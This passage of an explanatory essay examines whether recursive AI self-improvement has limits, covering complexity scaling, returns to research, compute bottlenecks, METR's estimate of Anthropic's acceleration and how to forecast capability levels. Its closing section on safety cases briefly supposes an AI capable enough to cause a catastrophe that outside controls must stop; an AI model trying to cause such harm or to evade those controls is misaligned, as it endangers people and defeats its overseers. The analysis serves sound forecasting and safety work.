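Even a sealed system can gain a great deal, because algorithmic information doesn't measure computation time. Shannon's perfect chess program is short, so a complete table of perfect moves contains hardly more algorithmic information than the rules of the game. But a player with the table could find the best move at once, while a player with only the rules would need longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, AIXItl's code length grows only logarithmically with the limits l and t, but it can match far longer programs by using an enormous amount of computation.

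Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. The proof uses "can" in two senses. In one sense, a system can already do whatever it will ever manage to do, which makes self-improvement impossible by definition. But people who ask what an AI can do usually mean what it can do soon, with the resources it has. For example, programmers have written chess programs that beat them, but this doesn't mean the programmers could already play that well themselves.

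Other items on the list concern testing. Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem, implies that no program can check arbitrary programs for a property such as high intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that designers can avoid this by working with programs they have built for a purpose, but argues that comparing versions is still difficult, for example when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Undetected errors could also build up over generations. These are serious practical difficulties, but none proves that improvement must stop at any particular level.

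He concludes that the upper limits are probably very far away, with "plenty of room for improvement". A system that reached them would look superintelligent to us, even though its improvement was finite.

### When more computing power buys little

A problem can be solvable in principle but remain impractical even with far more computing power. In the satisfiability problem, a formula links n statements, each true or false, and the task is to decide whether any combination of values makes the whole formula true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, so doubling the computing power allows only one more statement to be handled in the same time.

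The table compares this with problems that take n² or n³ steps. In each case, the computer can at first handle a problem of size 100. The last increase, a factor of 10³², is Forethought's rough estimate of how much effective compute would grow if AI used all the sun's energy.

| Increase in computing power | Size if n² steps | Size if n³ steps | Size if 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
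| 10⁶ times | 100,000 | 10,000 | 120 |
| 10¹² times | 100 million | 1 million | 140 |
| 10³² times | 10¹⁸ | about 5 × 10¹² | 206 |

If computing power grew exponentially forever, the values in the last column would eventually exceed any finite number, but they would grow slowly and at a constant rate. An intelligence explosion that multiplied computing power by 10³² would barely double the size of the hardest formulas the AI could be sure of solving.

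This limit applies to exact solutions in the worst case. Many formulas that arise in practice are much easier, and a good approximation is often enough. Exhaustive search of chess is infeasible, but Deep Blue beat the world champion without it. That victory depended on new ideas as well as faster chips, and a more intelligent designer could find more such ideas. It therefore doesn't follow, as Yampolskiy argues, that better approximations for the hardest classes of problem will come only from more hardware, not higher intelligence.

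### Some of the limits are only conjectures

Turing's, Blum's and Löb's results are theorems, so no future AI will overturn them. Many claims about how much computation a problem requires are conjectures, which rest mainly on the fact that researchers haven't found a faster method. Two of the best-known conjectures of this kind turned out to be false in October 2026.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. For decades researchers found only slight improvements, and they used the supposed difficulty of these two problems as evidence that many others were hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams,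 2026) gives methods that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps.

Anthropic's AI, Claude, discovered the central algorithm. The two authors simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean. Other researchers had already reduced both problems to calculating selected entries of a large matrix product. Earlier fast methods calculated every entry, while the new one skips operations used only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas themselves without success.

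A proved limit on one type of algorithm does not bind a system that can switch to another type. For example, any method for finding shortest routes that works only by comparing the lengths of paths needs on the order of n³ steps. That theorem still holds, but it does not apply to the new method, which converts the problem into counting triangles in networks without lengths.

The practical gain is tiny so far. For a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the work by less than 2%, and the method's constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous, far outweigh that saving. Even without those factors, the method would not become twice as fast as the textbook one until lists reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. Both researchers expect better exponents to follow. Each improvement would also speed up dozens of problems connected to these two problems, including versions of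 the knapsack problem and the comparison of tree-shaped data.

The new technique doesn't appear to help with the satisfiability problem, for which researchers conjecture that no method can reduce the 2 in 2ⁿ to any smaller number. If that conjecture were also disproved, the consequences would depend on how many steps the better method took. A millionfold increase in computing power would allow 21 more statements, instead of 20, if the method took 1.9ⁿ steps, and 9,900 more if it took n³ steps.

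## Do diminishing returns stop AI self-improvement?

Diminishing returns make each further gain in AI smaller or harder to achieve, but they limit the total only if the gains shrink fast enough. Progress could also speed up for years before slowing. Whether AI progress is accelerating now, how long an acceleration could last and whether progress has a limit are therefore separate questions. Test scores can help answer the first, but no measurement can show what would happen after infinitely many rounds of improvement.

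### Shrinking gains with and without a limit

As an earlier example showed, the total of gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually passes every level, though very slowly. If round n of improvement adds 1/n² instead of 1/n, the gains are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the total never passes 1.65. In both series, returns diminish from each round to the next.

Anyone who watches from the start can soon tell the 1/n and 1/n² series apart, because after four rounds their totals are 2.08 and 1.42. But forecasters join partway through and don't know which round they are in. If they find that gains are shrinking by about 2% a round, they could be at round 50 of the 1/n series or round 100 of the 1/n² series. The table sets the latest gain to one unit and follows both series from there.

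| Further rounds | Units added if gains follow 1/n | Units added if gains follow 1/n² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.03 | 9.00 |
| 50 | 34.4 | 33.1 |
| 1,000 | 152 | 90 |
| 1 million | 495 | 99.5 |
| Endless | no limit | 99.5 |

Nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to see the difference in the first row. After 50 rounds the totals still differ by only about 4%, yet only one of the series has a ceiling. Even perfect measurements would not show whether capability has a ceiling, because the rule could change later, as with the growth equations.

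### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have good evidence that research becomes less productive over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, or grew about 35% a year, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. Across the American economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

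These figures describe human researchers in other fields, and they are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they look. Research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year while transistor numbers grew by 35%, so each 1% increase in effort came with about 5% more transistors. If better chips had increased research effort in proportion to their transistor numbers, chip progress would have sped up, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

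Whether diminishing returns stop self-improvement depends on the return to research, which is the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. In Jones's growth model this is λ/β, and fully automated research accelerates if it is above 1. The return was about 5 for chips, but Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply about a third for the American economy as a whole.

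Even a return of a third doesn't produce a ceiling. In Jones's model with a fixed number of researchers, λ = 1, β = 3 and a starting growth rate of 70% a year, technology improves tenfold in about 480 years and a hundredfold in about 480,000. It eventually passes every level, but too slowly to matter for planning.

The philosopher David Thorstad draws on this research in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that good ideas will become harder for AI to find too, that bottlenecks will slow the rest of the process, and that hardware will run into physical constraints. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. He concludes that advocates of the singularity have not given good enough reasons to expect sustained, accelerating growth.

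As the chip figures show, the first argument is incomplete without a number for the return to research. The argument about linear gains depends on the choice of scale, since a steady rise in a chess program's Elo score is also exponential growth in its strength. Neither scale measures how much a better AI would speed up research, and the feedback depends on that.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI did 90% of the work of research instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. That would limit the pace of progress, but not how far progress could eventually go.

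### Returns to research on AI software

The return to research seems much closer to 1 for AI software, so small errors in the estimate matter a lot. Eth and Davidson (2025) ask in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* how many times software efficiency doubles when researchers double their total effort. They look at past progress in several kinds of software and conclude that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns, even without more computer chips.

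In a companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate the return at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 0.6, as in the earlier example, a return of 0.4 means each doubling of software efficiency takes 87% longer than the one before. With a return of 1.2, each doubling takes 7% less time, and with a return of 3.6, it takes 26% less. The range is too wide to show whether automated research would speed up or slow down.

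In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns fall as software approaches its limits. They still thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress would fit into one year, but only about 20% likely that more than ten years would. Their model can produce a large but finite burst of progress, which ends because of diminishing returns.

The historical data come from people whose supply of computing power was growing quickly, so the data may be a poor guide to AI researchers working with a fixed supply.

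### Is computing power the bottleneck?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far additional research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, a company that could easily replace researchers with computers should have shifted its spending strongly towards computers. The elasticity of substitution measures the strength of that shift. When it is above 1, either input can largely replace the other, and when it is 0, more of one is useless without more of the other.

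Whitfill and Wu got conflicting results depending on how they measured computing. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour could replace it easily. When they instead counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest current models each company could afford, the elasticity was −0.10, which is effectively zero. Those models had grown so fast that cheaper computing had not bought many more such experiments.

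To see how much depends on the choice, suppose that labour and computing power start out equally important, and that AI then increases research labour a thousandfold while computing power stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times |
| 1 | about 32 times |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 0 | no increase |

The right specification depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test on a small model reliably predicts what will work on a large one, raw computing power is the better measure. Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power their teams get. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

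### Improvements that work only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that small experiments can mislead. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made AI training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without the main innovations from that period and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Using other published work, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of ten.

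Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with the computing power used for training, so experiments on small models miss most of it. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as efficiency multiplying by 1.5 each year for small models and by 2.5 for the largest. Over ten years, those rates compound to gains of about 58 times and 9,500 times.

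If algorithms improve mainly by making better use of larger computers, automated research on fixed hardware could stall. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to a million adds nothing. In this model, capability stays bounded when compute is fixed, even if algorithms improve without end.

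They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same history. Developers expected to have much more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large computers. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that suit the computers they had. Past data can't show how many such algorithms there are to find.

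### Weak loops that are strong together

Besides doing software research, AI can speed up its own development by improving chip design and earning money to buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, model a network of research fields that use one another's results. They put the strength of every connection into a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly progress in the network produces further progress. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

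For example, suppose 1% better software raises the flow of new software improvements by 0.7% and the flow of new hardware improvements by 0.4%. Suppose also that 1% better hardware raises the hardware flow by 0.7% and the software flow by 0.4%. Each field on its own is below the 1% threshold. But if both improve by 1%, both flows rise by 1.1%, so together they accelerate.

The simulated path to a singularity within six years, described earlier, relies on loops of this kind and leaves out bottlenecks, so it is better evidence that feedback between fields can be strong than that it will be. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than the one inside AI research, and they exclude the slower loops from their estimate of how strong the feedback is today.

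### How strong is the feedback now?

Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

return to research × ε × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The 6.5 comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. Scores rise by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, or by about 4.5 points when it doubles.

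The remaining term, ε, is the proportional rise in research effort from each additional point on the index. For the product to exceed 1, ε has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds 4.5 points and roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to make the next doubling of efficiency arrive as quickly as the last. With a higher ε, each doubling arrives faster than the one before.

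One point is a small difference. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Under this model of self-improvement, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker still.

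On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably growing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So the calculation doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is also less certain than it looks, because Cunningham and colleagues list three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing and use the lowest. In the next table, only that estimate changes.

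| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed for each point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. Other uncertainties raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and each point has to contribute more. The result is most useful as a list of quantities to measure, few of which AI companies have published.

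### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gives the most direct evidence about the present pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Their estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year.

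METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When the evaluators included models from every developer, their estimate fell to 1.4. They suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Many of the benchmarks are also nearly saturated, so they distinguish poorly between the strongest models.

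The evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They tentatively attribute most of the present acceleration to AI, but think other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

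The pace of AI progress can double without progress becoming self-sustaining. Suppose the product of Cunningham and colleagues' three terms is 0.5, well below the threshold. Each unit of growth from hiring people and buying chips then leads to another half a unit through AI's help with research, that half leads to a quarter, and so on. The total approaches 2, for the same reason that the pieces of Aristotle's stick never add up to more than the stick. Algorithmic progress would settle at twice the rate it would have had without AI's help, or at 2.5 times that rate if the product were 0.6.

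METR's finding is therefore compatible with feedback above or below the threshold. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev similarly shows that, in his model, more computers or staff can make progress fast even when feedback is weak, and a self-amplifying process can at first be too slow to notice.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

A total's growth rate can also rise when each part grows at a constant rate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined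 revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The combined growth rate keeps rising toward tenfold a year but never exceeds it.

A single large jump can have a similar effect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may have scored so well in spring 2026 because it used more computing power than the trend would predict. If so, progress could slow again once computing power returns to trend. METR's later finding about training compute is evidence against this explanation for the whole year.

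Mowshowitz also points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single step up at Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

Ramez Naam is sceptical of the scores themselves, because Anthropic may tune its models to its own benchmarks and its scores are not directly comparable with those Epoch publishes. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that Naam used a Claude Opus model to convert Mythos Preview's internal score to the public scale. The check is sensible because a change of scale between an old score and a new one can look like progress. METR's lower figure for all developers somewhat supports his worry.

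Another objection is that the scores may be accurate but measure too narrow a kind of progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *Brakes on an intelligence explosion* (2025) that language models have improved through broad work on data across many subjects, so automating a narrow set of research tasks might not speed up progress much. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, AI gets rapidly better at tasks with easily checked answers, including the improvement of algorithms, while its broader abilities improve slowly. METR's figures also come from well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely the figures track broader ability.

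### How much help does a doubling take?

If AI really has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or about four- to ninefold.

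Diminishing returns raise the requirement further, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and the same help then achieves less each month. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses that after several months AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a ten- to twelvefold gain in research effort over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 would have been enough to reach the threshold. But a twelvefold gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in research effort, about 3.5-fold if experiments matter as much as labour. The staff were also using internal models stronger than Opus 4.8, so the gain has to be spread over more than 16 points.

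Suppose AI multiplied research effort by ten once, then stopped getting better at research. By Cotra's reasoning, if the return to research were 1, algorithms would at first improve much faster. Growth would then fall back to its old rate as ideas became harder to find, leaving algorithms ten times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. A lasting acceleration requires AI's contribution to keep growing. Cotra thinks it probably will, and notes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

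### How a self-amplifying phase can end

Burtsev offers a way to think about how long that growth could continue. His "reproduction number" resembles the one epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is how strongly a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, approval and the rest of the development process. The last term, σ (sigma), is how quickly research becomes harder as capability rises. Small improvements lead to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and their effects fade if R is below 1.

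Suppose a gain in capability could raise research productivity by 40%, but only half of that increase reaches the next system. Then χa is 0.2. If the same gain makes further research 10% harder, R is 2. If it makes further research 40% harder, R is 0.5.

Burtsev considers a research approach with a finite frontier at a capability of 1. In his main example, σ is 2/(1 − x), where x is current capability, so research gets harder without limit as x approaches 1. Suppose χa stays at 5.

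| Capability, x | Difficulty, σ | Reproduction number, R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 |

The self-amplifying phase ends at 0.6. For illustration, Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. With those values, amplification would carry AI past human level but end before superintelligence. Capability would keep rising after that, because an R below 1 means only that improvements no longer amplify one another.

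The phase could also last longer than an estimate from any one company's figures, because companies learn from one another's publications, software and former employees. As with the research fields in the earlier example, each company can have an R below 1 while the industry as a whole has an R above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons why the "growth spurts" they expect could end. First, some parts of AI development have little room to improve. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, research can at most double that efficiency. Second, AI might be unable to improve other parts, which would then slow overall progress, like the slower half of the economy in the earlier example.

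Outside limits could also end the phase. Shortages of electricity or money might slow the growth of computing power. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. New rules on releasing AI models could slow revenue growth, and therefore chip purchases.

METR saw evidence, not available to the public, about how soon such limits might apply. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Calculating Burtsev's R or checking Cunningham and colleagues' return to research would require that kind of information. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that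 its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

Forecasts made before this evidence now look cautious. In a 2025 pilot study by METR, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and skilled general forecasters gave 8%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These misses are a reason to doubt confident predictions that diminishing returns will soon dominate, but we can't infer from them what will happen after next year.

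### Where would a limit be?

Burtsev's frontier applies to one research approach, and he doesn't treat it as final. A new type of algorithm could move it, as the transformer did for language models, and start another self-amplifying phase. Whether a series of such phases has a limit depends on how quickly the gain from each new approach shrinks, as with Chalmers's series of machines. AI has had too few major changes of approach to show whether those gains are shrinking.

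Physical limits imply a ceiling for a given supply of energy and matter, but present returns to research don't show how high it is. Forethought roughly estimated that software could become about 10¹² times as efficient. If the Epoch index kept rising by 4.5 points with every doubling of effective compute, that efficiency gain would add about 180 points, or about eleven times the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

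## How can a forecaster state "arbitrarily capable" in finite terms?

A forecaster can replace "arbitrarily capable" with a list of finite capability levels, and give each level a range of likely dates and a chance that AI never reaches it. This format is a proposal, not an established standard, but it builds on an existing measure called the first-crossing time, T(c), which is the earliest date at which the capability measure reaches level c. Burtsev reports his simulation results as first-crossing times in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*.

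### Building the statement

The forecaster first has to choose a measure. Burtsev's measure uses a fixed set of research tasks and a fixed standard for completing them. For each date, it takes the lowest cost of doing each task at constant resource prices, then averages the logarithms of how many times cheaper the tasks have become. Exponentiating this average gives the typical factor by which costs have fallen. If half the tasks become 100 times cheaper and the others stay the same, the typical factor is 10.

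If nobody could complete a task at any price at the start, its starting cost was infinite, and this measure becomes infinite on the day a system first completes the task. The set should therefore include only tasks that someone can already do, and forecasters should list new abilities separately.

The forecast also needs a resource budget, such as one gigawatt of electricity for developing and running the system. Without a budget, a claim about a ceiling is unclear, because a system that can't pass some level on one gigawatt might pass it with all the sun's energy.

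The last choice is a range of levels, from the lowest that would affect anyone's decisions up to a maximum, c_max. For each level c in the range, the forecaster gives two kinds of probability:

- P(T(c) ≤ t), the chance that AI reaches level c by date t;
- P(T(c) = ∞), the chance that it never does. (The ∞ is only a label for "never".)

A forecaster can restate "AI will be arbitrarily capable by 2040" as "for every capability level c up to c_max, the chance that AI reaches c by 2040 is at least 90%", where c_max is the highest level the forecast covers and 90% stands for the forecaster's own estimate. A system that reaches c_max has also reached every lower level, so the claim holds for the whole range if it holds for c_max. On a single scale, "arbitrarily" therefore adds nothing once the forecaster has named c_max. The lower levels still need their own forecasts because they come earlier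 and people have to prepare for them. If the forecast covers several measures, such as mathematics and persuasion, each needs its own top level.

### What it takes to remove the top level

A nonzero chance of reaching each level isn't enough to justify dropping c_max and saying that AI will pass every level. Suppose the chance of ever reaching level 10ⁿ is 1/2ⁿ. AI then has a 50% chance of reaching 10, a 25% chance of reaching 100 and about a 1.6% chance of reaching a million. Every level is possible, but the chance of passing all of them is smaller than every number in this series, so it is zero. A forecaster with these beliefs is certain that there is a ceiling but doesn't know where it is.

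To drop c_max, the forecaster must also assume that the chance of AI reaching a level stays above some fixed positive number, however high the level. If that number is 5%, there is at least a 5% chance that AI has no ceiling. Evidence about levels up to a million can't establish this assumption, because it also covers every level above a million. On any test where finite memory implies a highest score, the assumption also requires the budget to grow without limit, because a fixed budget would cap the score.

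Adding a deadline makes the claim stronger still. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes the economist Robert Solow, who distinguished a quantity that eventually exceeds any bound from one that "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas". The second claim requires the quantity to grow without limit as it approaches a particular date. If AI improves in separate rounds, this means infinitely many rounds in a finite time.

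### When some simulated paths blow up

Forecasters often run a model thousands of times with different assumptions and average the results. Averaging fails if some of the runs have already passed a singular date. In this invented example, every path follows the power law with r = 1.2 and starts from a capability of 1 in 2027. The paths differ only in how fast they grow. All dates refer to the start of the year.

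| Share of paths | Singular date | Capability in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | no value |
| 20% | 2037 | 3,125 |
| 40% | 2043 | 32 |
| 20% | 2051 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 2067 | 3.1 |

The average capability for 2035 is undefined because the fastest tenth of the paths have no value to average. The median is 32, which the forecaster can find by ranking those paths above the rest, without knowing how high they go.

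The forecaster could force a finite average out of these paths by leaving out the fastest tenth, capping the capability that tenth can reach, or letting each round double capability but setting a minimum length for a round.

| Treatment of the fastest tenth | Average for 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | about 710 | 32 |
| Ceiling at a million | about 100,000 | 32 |
| Ceiling at a trillion | about 100 billion | 32 |
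| No round shorter than a month | about 7 billion | 32 |
| No round shorter than a week | about 10²⁵ | 32 |

The last four averages depend almost entirely on the fastest tenth of paths. But leaving out that tenth is the worst choice, because it discards the cases that matter most for safety. It also wouldn't work reliably in a larger simulation, where some of the remaining paths would be minutes from their own singular dates and would dominate the average.

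A ceiling and a minimum round length still belong in the model, because real systems have both. The forecaster should treat each as uncertain and draw a different value for each run. Suppose the ceiling has a 2% chance of being below 10, a 5% chance of being below 100, a 10% chance of being below 1,000 and a 30% chance of being below a million. Suppose also that each path follows its curve until it reaches its ceiling. The example then gives these forecasts:

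| Level | Chance by the start of 2035 | Median date | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | late 2032 | 2% |
| 100 | 29% | August 2036 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 27% | December 2038 | 10% |
| 1 million | 7% | mid-2049 | 30% |

The table stops at a million, on the assumption that no decision depends on anything higher. A minimum round of a month would hardly change it. The ceiling matters more. Without one, the median date for a million would be the end of 2041. (The jump to 2049 is so large because the example has only five groups of paths.)

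An average date would also be undefined, since any chance of "never" makes it infinite. A median avoids this problem unless the chance of "never" reaches 50%, in which case the forecaster can report that chance instead. But a median doesn't show how early the fastest paths arrive, so a forecast for safety planning should also include an early date. In the example, the fastest tenth of paths would reach 1,000 in spring 2032 if no ceiling stopped them, more than six years before the median.

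### Roodman's exploding economies

David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, dealt with the same difficulty in a model of the world economy. Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rose from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models this growth as a power law with random shocks. In Roodman's preferred version, r is about 1.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

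The shocks make every simulated history different. In one, the economy explodes by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible rather than inevitable, but he found that, starting from 2019, the economy had only about a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of never exploding. The median explosion date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

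Roodman reports percentiles of 10,000 simulated paths and assigns a date of ∞ to any path that never explodes, so the median is well defined. He also derives a formula for the share of paths that have exploded by a given date. This share is above zero at every moment after the start, so an average would have been useless because the model's average gross world product is technically infinite even one day into the simulation.

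The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ shows how much confidence a model can produce when the forecaster doesn't allow for the model being wrong. Roodman notes that his simulations account for random events and imprecise estimates but not for uncertainty about the model's structure. When he used only data up to 2000, the median explosion date was 2031, or 2022 with another economist's estimates of early output. No explosion had occurred by the end of 2022. The model also predicted faster growth in recent decades than occurred.

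Finite levels make the model easier to check, because nobody could observe an infinite economy in 2047. The curve Roodman fitted to the same data reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Growing to that level from 2019 would take about 11% a year, compared with growth of under 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. Anyone can see well before 2037 whether growth is near that pace.

Roodman doesn't expect one either. He points out that real innovations take time to spread, and that these delays prevent infinities but still let output become enormous. In another of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources, so output shoots upward and then collapses to almost nothing. A first-crossing time would record when output first reached a given level, but not the collapse. If it matters whether a capability lasts, the forecast should require AI to stay above the level for, say, a year.

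### One safeguard for every level, or a safeguard for each

The order of "every" and "some" can also change what a safety claim means. "For each capability level, some safeguard works" allows a different safeguard at each level, whereas "Some safeguard works at every level" requires the same safeguard to work at all of them.

Secret codes are a simple example. An attacker who can only try keys one at a time may need 2ⁿ attempts to find an n-bit key. A long enough key can therefore resist any given number of attempts, but no single key can resist every number. If the attacker's capability has a finite top level, one key can be enough. A 400-bit key has more than 10¹²⁰ possible values, which exceeds Lloyd's limit on the operations the universe has performed so far. Some codes are secure even without a top level. With a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only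 once, every message of the right length fits the intercepted text equally well, so no amount of computing reveals the right one.

AI developers may similarly need different safety arguments at different levels of capability. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts these arguments into four types: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or developers can defer to the judgement of other AI systems they have reason to trust. The first argument fails once a system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer could then move to the second or third, so each level might have a safety argument even though no single argument covers every level.

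Such a plan works only if developers know which level their system has reached and have the next safeguard ready in time. Burtsev's simulations show how much the available time can vary. They all start in 2026 and use the levels given earlier for human-level AI, superintelligence and the ceiling, and they differ only in how strongly AI feeds back into AI research.

| Strength of feedback | Years to human level | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
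|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

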